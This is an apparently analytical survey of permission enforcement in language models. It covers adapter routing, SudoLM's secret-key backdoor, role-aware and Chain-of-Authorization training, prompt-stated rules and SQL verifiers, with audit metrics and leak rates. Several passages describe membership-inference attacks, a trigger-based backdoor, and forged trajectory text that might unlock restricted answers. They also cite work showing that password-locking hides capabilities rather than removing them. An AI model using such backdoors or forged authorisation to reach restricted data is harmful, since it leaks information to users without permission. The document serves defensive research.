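The component that picks the adapters needs care too. *SEQR* (2025) points out that an organisation with strict security can't train it on documents from several silos, because attackers could extract information about those documents from it. SEQR therefore selects the adapter that responds most strongly to the input, which takes no training. (It also credits AdapterSwap, a system from 2024, with using separate adapters to control access for different users.)

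### What counts as correct

Jayaraman and colleagues use $S_u$ for the set of domains that user $u$ may access. They call a response relevant to $S_u$ if the model produces it using the weights that training on those domains changed, together with any weights that belong to no domain. They consider access control correct if every response is relevant to $S_u$ for the user who asked.

They prove that all three designs meet this definition. The proof is fairly simple because training on a group of domains changes only the adapters assigned to that group, and the system loads only the adapters assigned to the user. It assumes that the system correctly looks up each user's domains.

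Taken literally, the definition is slightly too loose for Union. The handbook's text changes all three of the company's adapters, including Ana's, which also learned from the pay policy. If the system answered Chao with Ana's adapter, it would be using weights that the handbook had changed, and the response would count as relevant. The actual design doesn't do this, because the map sends Chao to the right adapter. But the condition that keeps the pay policy safe is stricter than the definition:

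$$domains(l) \subseteq S_u \quad \text{for every loaded adapter } l$$

Here $domains(l)$ is the set of all domains that adapter $l$ has learned from.

### The audit game

A proof about a design doesn't rule out mistakes in the software. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore describe an audit, in which the auditor can pose as any user. At the made-up company, one round could go like this:

1. The auditor poses as someone with access only to the pay policy, asks what raise engineers will get, and records the answer.
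2. The auditor then poses as someone with access only to the design file and asks the same question.
3. The auditor scores both answers for how much they reveal about the pay policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares the scores.

The average difference over many questions is the access advantage. The system passes if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,relv(f(q), S_u) \ominus relv(f(q), S_v)\,\big] \ge \alpha$$

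where $f(q)$ is the model's answer to question $q$, $relv$ is the relevance score and $\alpha$ is the pass mark. The questions come from the first user's domains, $S_u$, and the second user's domains, $S_v$, must not overlap with them. The symbol $\ominus$ stands for whichever comparison suits the score. The auditor has to invent users for this, because any two of the company's real employees share at least the handbook.

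Jayaraman and colleagues use two versions of this measure, and in both they treat a higher number as better.

The **Utility Gap Index** (UGI) compares answer quality. If the right adapter answers 55% of a domain's questions correctly and another domain's adapter answers 5%, the gap is 0.50. The index averages the absolute gaps over all pairs of domains that don't overlap. For accuracy, which requires an answer to match the expected text exactly, the researchers conclude that access control is working if the gap is above 0.2.

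The **Domain Distinguishability Index** (DDI) uses membership inference, a type of attack that tests whether a text was in a model's training data. The auditor has training texts from the active domain and from another domain. A simple attack scores each text by how well the model predicts it, since models tend to predict text from their training data better. The main version of the index is the probability that a random text from the active domain scores higher than a random text from the other domain. A value of 0.5 means the auditor is guessing, and 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated.

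### How the three designs performed

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 3 |
| WMDP | Questions on hazardous knowledge | 3 |
| RCV1 | Reuters news from 1996 and 1997 | 4 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 |
| PubMedQA | Medical research articles with questions | 10 |

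When each user had one domain, the accuracy gap reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA. The DDI was between 0.93 and 1.00 on every dataset except PubMedQA, for both models and all five attacks.

Users with two domains are a harder case. These are Llama's accuracy gaps:

| | Activate | Merge | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
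| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Union has the largest gap on every dataset, and Mistral shows the same pattern (0.27, 0.21 and 0.62 on SimpleQA). Merge mostly does worse than Activate with two domains but better with more. Union keeps its gap even with more than four domains. Jayaraman and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

Activate and Merge have small gaps because their adapters interfere and the permitted user gets worse answers, not because these designs leak. An auditor can't tell from the gap alone which of the two users accounts for it. The gap is 0.60 when permitted users get 60% right and others get nothing right, and also when permitted users get 90% right and others 30%. Since the index uses absolute differences, it would even count a case in which the wrong adapter did better.

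The large gap on SimpleQA must also come mainly from questions that the adapters had already seen. Llama's single-domain adapters answered 55% of their training questions correctly, but only 2% of new ones. Training questions suit an access test, because the facts in the training documents are the ones that need protection, but they tell us less about how helpful the assistant would be day to day. A single adapter trained on all ten domains answered 17% of the new questions, so separating the domains lowered accuracy on new questions for this small dataset. Jayaraman and colleagues expect the loss to shrink with more data per domain.

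### When the domains are alike

PubMedQA gives a very different result. The researchers created its ten domains by having software group similar articles together. With two domains per user, the gaps were between 0.00 and 0.01 for both models and all three designs, so users with the wrong adapter got answers that scored about as well as everyone else's. (The task has no exact-match accuracy, so these gaps come from other measures of similarity to the expected answer.)

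The weights were just as separate as in the other experiments, and by the paper's definition access control worked perfectly. But the domains all come from one collection of medical articles, so adapters trained on different domains apparently learn much the same style and general medicine. Some measures also left little room for a gap between the right adapter and a wrong one. On one that counts shared word sequences, even the right adapter scored only about 0.10 out of 1.

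The DDI for single domains on PubMedQA ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 for Llama, depending on the attack. The strongest attack compared the fine-tuned model with its base model and identified the active domain almost perfectly. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that the DDI is the better measure of access control because it detects the separation even where answer quality doesn't. That seems right for checking that the software loads the correct adapter, but the DDI is much less useful for auditing what users can learn.

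### Separate weights and shared facts

Suppose someone copies the engineers' 4% raise into the staffing notes of the design file. The design file's adapter learns the figure, and when Chao asks about pay, the assistant may well give it. Chao may use every weight behind the answer, so the response is relevant to Chao's domains. The rest of the design file is still very different from the pay policy, so the DDI would stay close to 1. The UGI would hardly change either, because it averages over many questions.

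Chao could also have found the figure by opening the design file, so the mistake was in the document and the adapter only reproduced it. Still, the example shows that a secret can be in the wrong adapter even when the score is near 1, because the score only measures whether an auditor can tell which adapter is active.

The DDI is better at catching large mistakes. If a bug loaded every adapter for every user, texts from all domains would be equally familiar to the model, and the score should fall towards 0.5. The score was about 0.5 for a comparison model that relied on a written instruction to keep the domains apart.

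Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues interpret the same index in the opposite way. Their merged adapters scored about 0.61, and they regard anything above 0.5 as a sign of weak privacy protection. This is the usual view in privacy research, where a successful membership attack is a leak. The two views are about different attackers. If Ana attacks an adapter she is allowed to use, she learns only about documents she could already read, but if Ben reaches the same adapter by mistake, he learns about documents he may not read. A high score is therefore also a reason to worry about loading errors, because an adapter that is easy to recognise by its training texts has probably memorised a lot of them.

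A server that switches between many adapters may load the wrong one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) uses secure hardware to protect both the adapter and the requests, but covers a service with one fixed adapter. It leaves which client may use which adapter to future work, and suggests testing a service with many adapters by alternating between different owners' adapters and checking which one was actually in memory.

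Adapters can also give users different versions of the same records. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) trains some adapters on the original data and others on versions with masked details or added noise, and a key determines which kind a request can use. The company could give Ben an adapter that has learned how the pay policy works but not the figures. This would depend on how well the company removes the figures from the training data, as it would with a shared model.

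Alabdulkareem and colleagues suggest a simpler use of adapters to help prevent everyday leaks. When Ana writes to Ben, the software could load only the adapters both may use, those for the budget and the handbook. The assistant then couldn't include any of the pay policy in her email.

### What the base model already knows

An adapter adds to a base model that every user shares. Switching off a biology adapter therefore removes what the adapter learned, but not the biology the base model learned in pretraining.

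This helps explain why users without permission still received many correct answers when Li and colleagues tested Permissioned LLMs with a separate submodel for each subject. Public users got the base model, and users with the wrong permissions got a randomly chosen submodel for another subject.

Their results for permitted users show how much the submodels had to protect in the first place. This is the share of multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly:

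| | WMDP, base model | WMDP, right submodel | MMLU, base model | MMLU, right submodel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28% | 52% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 60% | 49% | 55% |

On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the right submodel adds only five or six percentage points, so even if the separation is perfect, someone with no permissions gets nearly as many answers right as someone with all of them. On WMDP, the right submodel adds between 17 and 24 points.

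Jayaraman and colleagues knew of this problem and looked for data that the base models had probably not seen. They note that WMDP, GPQA and SimpleQA were created after the models were pretrained. But recent questions can test older knowledge, and much of the biology and chemistry in WMDP was in textbooks long before its questions were written. SecureLLM's test with animal names avoids this, because a model could not have learned in pretraining that a column called "pony" shows whether an appliance is in stock.

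This limit matters little for the pay policy, as long as the company has kept the policy off the public internet. But the limit means switching adapters off can't withhold a subject like medicine.

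## Can a model learn to check permissions before it answers?

A company that wants to share medical knowledge with only some users has to train the shared model to respond differently to different people. The restricted knowledge stays in the weights, and the model's training determines who gets it. Researchers have tried this since 2024, first with a secret key and later by having the model write out a permission check before each answer.

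### A secret key

SudoLM, a 2024 method from Liu and colleagues, uses a key that works much like a password. The researchers make the key by joining ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary into a string that nobody would type by accident. If the key is in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that come before the user's message), the model should answer restricted questions in full. Without it, the model should refuse those questions and answer everything else as usual.

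Security researchers call this kind of trigger a backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors to make a model misbehave when the trigger appears, but Liu and colleagues use one to give authorized users access to restricted knowledge.

They train the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to the same question and marks one reply in each pair as better. For the medical version, the pairs look like this:

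| Question | Key | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Present | Full answer | Refusal |
| Medical | Absent | Refusal | Full answer |
| Anything else | Absent | Full answer | Refusal |

Let $x$ be the question, $k$ the key (or nothing, if it is absent), $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $f$, and $f_{ref}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

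$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f(y_w \mid k, x)}{f_{ref}(y_w \mid k, x)} - \beta \log \frac{f(y_l \mid k, x)}{f_{ref}(y_l \mid k, x)}\right)$$

Each fraction shows how much more likely a reply has become since training began. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

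The same medical question appears with and without the key, and the preferred reply switches. The key is therefore the only thing that can tell the model which reply to give. (The formulas in the paper cover only restricted questions with the key and public questions without it. The paper's description of the training data also includes refusals without the key, and the lock wouldn't work otherwise.)

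### How often the lock failed

Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of restricted knowledge. In the medical test, the restricted questions came from an online forum where patients ask doctors for advice, and GPT-4 wrote 1,000 unrelated questions for the public set. The other test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors. Since no model could have learned about these authors in pretraining, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on all 200, then trained it to restrict access to what it had learned about 20 of them.

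Llama 3 8B achieved an F1 score of 99.83 out of 100 on the medical test. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's full answers that it was right to give, and recall is the share of the questions it should have answered in full that it did answer in full.

A high F1 score can be misleading when most questions deserve an answer. In the author test, 4,000 requests deserved one and only 400 didn't, so a model with no lock at all would score 95.24, as Liu and colleagues note. A better measure of security is how many restricted questions the model answers without the key, which follows from the published precision and recall:

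| | Medical: F1 | Medical: answered without key | Authors: F1 | Authors: answered without key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lock | 75.00 | 100% | 95.24 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.75 | 0.8% | 97.84 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 | 0% | 98.97 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.83 | 0.5% | 97.06 | 11% |

The lock works very well for medicine, but Llama 3 still answers about 43 of the 400 locked author questions, probably because a model can recognise a medical question by its subject, whereas questions about locked and open authors look alike. To refuse correctly, the model has to learn which 20 names are restricted. Questions about a company's documents are more like the author questions, since one about the pay policy can look a lot like one about the budget.

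The medical test was also easy because none of the public questions were about medicine. A model could pass it without being able to handle a borderline question, such as one about coffee and sleep.

The lock otherwise did little harm to the models. When Llama 3 was given the key, GPT-4 scored its medical answers at 92.5, compared with 91.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

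### Wrong keys and only two levels

Liu and colleagues also tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 tokens). They report that in both tests every model refused every restricted question, whichever wrong key was used. This is a little odd, given that Llama 3 answered 11% of the locked author questions with no key.

They conclude that only an exact match unlocks the model. The test doesn't show this, because a random key has almost nothing in common with the real one. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token keys, and nobody will find the right one by guessing at random. A better test would change one token of the real key, or leave off the last one, and see whether the model still refuses.

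The bigger risk is that someone shares the key. Liu and colleagues warn about this and say organisations must manage keys securely. A company could reduce the risk by having its software insert the key after the user logs in, so that no employee sees it.

SudoLM also has only two levels of access, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. If the made-up company locked the pay policy, the budget and the design file with one key, Ben would need that key to ask about the budget, and it would also give him the pay policy. Liu and colleagues suggest that future versions could use several keys. The model would have to learn what each key unlocks and how to handle several keys at once.

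### Roles instead of keys

Research in 2025 moved from one secret key to many roles. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested models on organisations with 20 roles each. Software adds the user's role to every request, and the user can't edit it. The model has to learn from examples what each role may ask.

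They arrange the roles in a tree. In one organisation, a chief executive directly supervises 19 people. In the other, there are four department managers in between, each with a small team. Every question belongs to the lowest role that may ask it, and everyone above that role on the same branch may ask it too. If $\mathcal{S}(r')$ is the set of questions that belong to role $r'$, then role $r$ may ask

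$$\mathcal{A}(r) = \bigcup_{r' \le r} \mathcal{S}(r')$$

where $r' \le r$ means that $r$ is the same role as $r'$ or somewhere above it.

The made-up company doesn't fit into such a tree. Ana and Ben can both read the budget but Chao can't, so Ana and Ben would have to be on the same branch, one above the other. The higher one could read everything the other could. But Ana can't read the design file and Ben can't read the pay policy. Overlapping permissions like these are common in companies, such as when people from several departments work on one project.

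Almheiri and colleagues compare three methods:

- A small BERT-type model, which classifies text but doesn't write any, reads the request and the role and decides whether to grant access.
- A large language model makes the same decision by writing "True" or "False".
- A large language model either answers the question or refuses, without a separate decision. The researchers call this role-conditioned generation.

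The data came from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and from questions that GPT-4.1 mini wrote to suit each role. Software sorted the Dolly entries into groups by similarity and assigned them to roles. The researchers then made four examples from each training question by pairing it with the lowest role permitted to ask it, the role above that, a role inside the organisation that may not ask it, and a role that doesn't exist.

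The best model for each method on each dataset did as follows. The last two columns show how often the model correctly refused people inside the organisation with the wrong role, and people with a role from outside it:

| | Accuracy | Granted wrongly | Denied wrongly | Wrong role refused | Outsider refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly: small classifier | 90.0% | 18.9% | 4.7% | 81.1% | 99.8% |
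| Dolly: large classifier | 88.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Dolly: generation | 79.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 73.3% | 99.8% |
| GPT-written: small classifier | 85.6% | 27.9% | 6.2% | 72.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-written: large classifier | 89.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 74.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-written: generation | 85.3% | 30.0% | 5.5% | 70.0% | 95.8% |

Despite an accuracy of 90%, even the best models grant 19% to 30% of the requests from people inside the organisation who have the wrong role. The models have little trouble recognising outsiders, but they find this kind of mismatched authorisation difficult, and it is the usual case inside a company.

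(The table leaves out requests with garbled role names, such as "01.02" for "1.2". The same models refused only between 32% and 65% of those, but this matters less if software always inserts the role correctly.)

Part of the difficulty may come from the data. In the Dolly version, the software's grouping determines who may ask what, and an instruction on the edge of a group could easily have gone to another role. No model could work out such a boundary from the meaning of the question alone. But the models made similar mistakes on the questions GPT-4.1 mini wrote for particular roles. The results there also varied a lot between runs and types of organisation. The large classifier's rate of wrong grants was 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 24.1 points.

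Models both wrongly granted and wrongly denied access more often when roles had numbers like "1.2" instead of names like "CEO", perhaps because they didn't reliably learn that "1" is above "1.1". The task was much easier when a rule was the same for everyone. In a separate test, a model refused over 99% of questions on topics that nobody was allowed to ask about.

Role-conditioned generation did worse than the classifiers at deciding access, possibly because the model has to decide whether the user has permission within the first few words of its reply, while also working out what to say. Letting the model write down its decision before it answers may help.

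### Chain-of-Authorization

In March 2026, Li and colleagues released Chain-of-Authorization, which does this. The system adds permission labels to the model's input, and the model writes a short trajectory, a fixed series of steps, before it replies. The input is

$$X = Prompt_{sys}(C_u, C_g) \oplus Context(E, C_e) \oplus Q$$

where $\oplus$ means that one piece of text follows another. The system prompt contains the user's permissions, $C_u$, and the labels on any tools the model can use, $C_g$. After that come the supplied documents, $E$, with their own labels, $C_e$, and finally the user's question, $Q$.

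The trajectory has three stages:

1. In the resource review, the model states which permissions the question, documents and tools require.
2. In the identity resolution, it states which permissions the user has.
3. In the decision, it compares the two and states whether they match.

The model then gives either a normal answer or a refusal. If $T$ is the trajectory and $Y$ the reply, the probability of producing both is

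$$\pi(Y, T \mid X) = \pi(T \mid X) \cdot \pi(Y \mid X, T)$$

The second factor means that the model has the finished trajectory in front of it when it writes the reply.

Li and colleagues make a matched, a mismatched and a public version of each training example. The matched version ends with the correct answer, and the other two end with a refusal. In the public version, the user's only label means "public".

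They then fine-tune the model in the ordinary way to predict each token of the trajectory and the reply. They consider this simplicity an advantage, since the method needs no special reward and should work with most models. But training penalizes a wrong decision no more than any other wrong token, even though the decision matters far more for security.

### Ben asks about pay

Suppose the made-up company trains its assistant this way on all four documents, and Ben asks what raise engineers will get next year. The model should write something like this:

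| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Resource review | The problem is about the pay policy. |
| Identity resolution | The user has permission for the budget, the handbook and the design file. |
| Decision | Permission mismatch. |
| Reply | Sorry, I cannot tell you this. |

If Ana asks, the second line lists the pay policy, the decision is a match, and the model tells her that engineers will get 4%.

The refusal protects the pay policy, but Ben doesn't get the answer he is entitled to, that the salary budget will grow by 3%. The method labels the question and then either answers or refuses. It has no step in which the model looks for an answer that Ben is allowed to see.

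The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the model wrongly writes in the first line that the question is about the budget. Ben has permission for the budget, so the decision is a match and the model answers. The decision controls only whether the model answers, not which weights it uses, so the model can still use what it learned from the pay policy. One wrong label could therefore give Ben the 4% figure.

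The trajectory itself can also reveal restricted information. If its first line said "redundancy plan", Ben would learn that such a plan exists, even though the model refused to discuss it. The company should therefore show users only the final reply.

### What the check costs

Li and colleagues tested the method on three open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the four datasets from their paper that have already come up, they used Mobile-Actions, a Google dataset of instructions for operating a phone. The table shows accuracy for permitted users, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with Chain-of-Authorization:

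| | Permission labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP | 3 | 61.77 → 59.59 | 68.16 → 67.76 | 67.48 → 68.98 |
| MMLU | 57 | 59.45 → 56.35 | 69.49 → 62.87 | 67.32 → 57.00 |
| SQuAD | 100 | 86.64 → 84.68 | 89.49 → 86.13 | 89.67 → 83.15 |
| COVID-QA | 1,234 | 63.15 → 60.87 | 67.59 → 62.14 | 65.97 → 57.94 |
| Mobile-Actions | 5 | 95.16 → 94.53 | 95.31 → 95.00 | 95.78 → 96.09 |

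Li and colleagues describe the performance as nearly identical to ordinary fine-tuning, which is fair for WMDP and Mobile-Actions, where there are only a few labels. With 57 labels or more, every model loses accuracy, and Mistral loses about ten percentage points on MMLU. The permission check removes almost all of Llama's MMLU gain from fine-tuning, since the model already scored 62% before fine-tuning.

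On all five datasets, the Chain-of-Authorization models refused nearly every request from users without permission, whether mismatched or public, and their accuracy on these requests fell to almost zero. Models with ordinary fine-tuning hardly ever refused. The Chain-of-Authorization results look far better than those of the role-aware models, but the tasks are different. Almheiri and colleagues' models had to learn each role's permissions from examples, while Chain-of-Authorization puts the user's permissions in the prompt, so the model only has to compare them with the request.

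Li and colleagues count any reply that contains the word "Sorry" as a refusal. This works for their models, which they trained to begin every refusal with that word, but it would also count a reply that apologised and then gave the answer. The near-zero accuracy suggests that such replies were rare.

### Who labels the question?

The input includes the labels on the documents and tools. The input formula above omits the question's own label, which Li and colleagues call $C_q$, but the model outputs it in the first line of the trajectory. The formula and the trajectory are therefore consistent only if the model works out the label from the wording of the question. The paper's methods section supports this reading by saying that the model "infers" the label. An earlier passage describes how the researchers assigned labels "to the question" in one experiment, but the context suggests that they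 mean the user's permissions.

Software already has the labels of documents and tools, so it can leave out a forbidden document or refuse to run a forbidden tool without using the model. The model is needed only to label the question, because the knowledge behind the answer is in the weights and has no label of its own. If the system supplied that label too, the model would only have to compare two lists, which ordinary software can do without mistakes.

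Inferring the label is a classification task that gets harder as labels become more alike. The three subjects in WMDP are quite distinct, but MMLU has separate labels for "college medicine" and "professional medicine", and many questions could belong to either. If the model picks the wrong one, it refuses a user who should have got an answer. This could well explain the lower accuracy on MMLU. If it were the whole explanation, Mistral would be mislabelling about 15% of the questions it could otherwise have answered.

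The refusal tests wouldn't reveal such a problem. Li and colleagues choose the mismatched user's permissions at random. Suppose that a model mislabels 15% of MMLU questions, that its mistakes are spread evenly over the 56 wrong labels, and that the user holds one of those labels at random. The wrong label lets the user in only if it happens to be the one that this user holds:

$$0.15 \times \frac{1}{56} \approx 0.003$$

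The model would still refuse 99.7% of the time. In a real organisation, the people most likely to ask about a restricted subject work on something close to it, and the model is most likely to confuse their permissions with the correct label. A harder test would give users the label most similar to the correct one. The refusals on WMDP are better evidence, because with only three labels a labelling mistake would give the user access about half the time.

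COVID-QA has nearly as many labels (1,234) as training examples (1,252), so the model can't have learned from examples what each label covers. It probably copies the label from the document in its input. That would be fine for a question about a supplied document, but the result would be little evidence about controlling access to knowledge in the weights.

In one of Li and colleagues' baselines, a small classifier, RoBERTa-base, labels the question before the system decides whether to let the main model reply. With Llama, this does about as well as Chain-of-Authorization for permitted users on WMDP (67.48% against 67.76%) but worse on MMLU (55.50% against 62.87%), so the large model seems better at telling similar subjects apart. Li and colleagues also report that this baseline refused unauthorised users less reliably than Chain-of-Authorization. This is surprising, because software that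 has the right label can't make a mistake when it compares the label with the user's permissions.

A company could combine the strengths of both by having the large model write the label and having software check it against the user's permissions, stopping the reply if the user lacked permission. The model could still write the wrong label, but the decision would always match the label.

### Users with extra permissions

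The subset rule lets people ask about anything they have permission for, however many other permissions they have. But in the matched training examples, Li and colleagues give the user exactly the permissions that the request requires. A model could learn from this that the user's permissions must be identical to the required ones.

Ben has three permissions, and most of his questions require only one. If the model had learned to look for identical lists, it would refuse him even when he asked about the handbook. The paper gives two conditions for a mismatch. Under the correct one, the user lacks a required permission. Under the other, the user has a permission that isn't required, so anyone with extra permissions would be refused. This may be a slip, but the paper describes no test with such users. They would be easy to add to both the training data and the tests.

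### Planting contradictions

Li and colleagues also tested whether the trajectory determines the reply, since the model might decide in some other way and write the trajectory only because its training examples had one. They gave Qwen3 1.7B, which they had trained on WMDP, requests from users with the right permission, and it refused none of them. They then introduced contradictions. In one case, the system prompt showed a valid permission, but the researchers forced the trajectory to include a statement that the permissions didn't match. They also planted contradictions in the user's permission in the system prompt, the resource review and the identity resolution. Any one of these contradictions raised the refusal rate from 0% to 100%.

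This is good evidence that the model uses what it has written. The changes to the trajectory are more informative than the change to the system prompt, because the model refused even though the user had permission. When the system prompt is changed to give the user the wrong permission, the result is an ordinary mismatch.

But the experiment only tests changing the trajectory from granting access to refusing it. The reverse matters more for security. Li and colleagues don't report whether the model would answer someone without permission who got "permission match" written into the trajectory. If the trajectory controls the reply as strongly as they conclude, the model probably would answer, and the company would have to make sure that only the model could write that part of the text. Without that test, we can't rule out that the model refuses whenever the trajectory looks inconsistent, which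 would be safer.

Li and colleagues also looked at the model's activations. At the end of the prompt, the activations for matched and mismatched requests overlapped, but by the end of the trajectory, matched, mismatched and public requests formed separate groups. They interpret this as the model working out the decision as it writes. That may be true, but by then the text already contains the decision, and different words would produce different activations anyway.

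### An unfair comparison with SudoLM

Chain-of-Authorization does far better than SudoLM in Li and colleagues' tests, but SudoLM wasn't designed for this task. Liu and colleagues built it for one key and two levels of access. Li and colleagues replace the key with up to 1,234 permission labels, which the model has to tell apart.

With Llama, their version of SudoLM answers only 14% of MMLU questions correctly for permitted users, compared with 62% for the original model and 25% for guessing. Something seems to have gone wrong in the training, because Liu and colleagues' own SudoLM, on a similar Llama model, kept its MMLU accuracy at about 64%.

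The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for SudoLM and a rate 20 to 100 times higher for their own method. They also found that Chain-of-Authorization couldn't learn to distinguish matched, mismatched and public users at $10^{-5}$, twice the rate they used for SudoLM. Preference training normally needs a lower rate than ordinary fine-tuning, so the choice isn't unreasonable in itself. But unlike the original, this version of SudoLM also had to learn new tokens for the permission labels.

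The comparison shows that a method built around a single key doesn't extend easily to many permissions, but it isn't evidence that SudoLM is bad at its original task.

All of these experiments used fairly small models. A larger model might be better at working out what a question is about, but size alone may not solve the problem, because the smallest of Li and colleagues' three models lost the least accuracy on MMLU. A larger model would also have learned more in pretraining, so it would have more to withhold.

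Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that training a model to respond only to a password hides its capabilities without removing them. Even a model that checked permissions perfectly would therefore still contain the restricted knowledge, so a company that relies on a learned check has to protect the model's weights as carefully as the documents it was trained on.

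## Can written instructions or changes to internal activations enforce permissions?

The quickest way to give a model permission rules is to write them in the system prompt, for example "Ben may read the budget, the handbook and the design file". This takes no training, and when Ben's permissions change, the company only has to edit the sentence. But this is learned enforcement, so the rule works only if the model follows it.

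Jayaraman and colleagues found that instructing a model not to discuss a text was ineffective in their adapter tests. It scored about 0.5 on the Domain Distinguishability Index, no better than guessing. This isn't surprising, because the instruction doesn't make the text less familiar to the model. The model might still refuse to answer questions about the text, so we need to test directly whether it answers or refuses.

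### Several rules at once

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models apply permissions given in the prompt. One test used OrgAccess, a synthetic benchmark from 2025 that covers 40 kinds of workplace permission, such as spending limits, location restrictions and access for outside vendors. Each question gives the model a user's role, permissions and request, and the model must choose between full access, partial access and rejection. Easy questions involve one permission, medium questions three and hard questions five.

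The table shows F1 scores averaged over the three possible answers. The first four rows are the benchmark's original results, and the last two are from Klisura and colleagues:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, rerun | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
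| GPT-4o-mini, rerun with a second step to check the first | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Every model gets much worse as the number of permissions grows, but the scores on the hard questions probably exaggerate how badly models follow permissions. Guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, while the ten smaller models in the original test were right on only 13% to 22% of the hard questions. Even Mistral Small 3.1, which had generated the questions and answers, scored in this range. Scores this far below chance suggest that the answer key is often based on a different interpretation of the rules than the models use.

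The rerun also shows that results depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored less than half its original score on the easy questions. In the original tests, models tended to choose partial access too often. In the rerun, GPT-4o-mini mostly rejected requests, and on the medium and hard questions it almost never granted full access to someone who should have had it.

### Tables and columns

Klisura and colleagues' main test has a more reliable answer key. They took two collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave every database four roles. The first role can see everything, the second can see only some tables, the third can see every table but only some columns, and the fourth can see very little. The model reads the policy and the question, then either writes a database query in SQL or refuses. A query $y$ is allowed for user $u$ if

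$$tab(y) \subseteq T_u \quad \text{and} \quad col(y,t) \subseteq C_u(t) \;\text{ for every table } t \in tab(y)$$

Here $tab(y)$ is the set of tables the query uses, and $T_u$ is the set the user may see. The second condition applies the same test to the columns in each table. This is the subset rule again. Ordinary software can check it exactly, and the researchers used such a check to label about 55,000 examples.

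They compared three designs. In the first, one model decides and writes the query. In the second, one model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a second model, the verifier, checks the query against it. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples from Spider. These are the F1 scores for refusals, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| | Spider: prompt only | Spider: verifier | Spider: fine-tuned | BIRD: prompt only | BIRD: verifier | BIRD: fine-tuned |
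| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | | 0.70 | 0.85 | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.83 | 0.88 | | 0.76 | 0.85 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning works best on Spider, but most of the benefit disappears on BIRD, whose databases and policies are more complicated. The verifier helps on both. In one example, a user who is allowed to see employees' names but not their salaries asks for the average salary. The single model writes the query anyway, while the verifier detects the salary column and refuses.

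The verifier in the table appears to have been GPT-4o-mini throughout, so a stronger model checked the smaller models' queries. When each model checked its own queries on Spider, Mistral improved only from 0.60 to 0.66 and DeepSeek from 0.83 to 0.85, while Llama fell from 0.71 to 0.66. Adding a verification step therefore helps little if the model doing it is weak.

A language model is also a strange choice of verifier here. Once the query exists, software can list its tables and columns and compare them with the policy, as it did to produce the labels. The database could also reject a forbidden query.

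### Wrongful disclosure and wrongful refusal

On BIRD, Klisura and colleagues also measured leakage, the rate at which a model grants a request it should refuse:

| Average length of the policy | One GPT model | GPT with a GPT verifier | Fine-tuned Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,700 characters | 12.8% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 8,000 characters | 22.8% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| 22,700 characters | 19.2% | 33.0% | 40.0% |

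The verifier is the safest design when policies are short, but it leaks more than the single model when they are long. A company that keeps adding exceptions to its prompt could easily end up with a policy that long.

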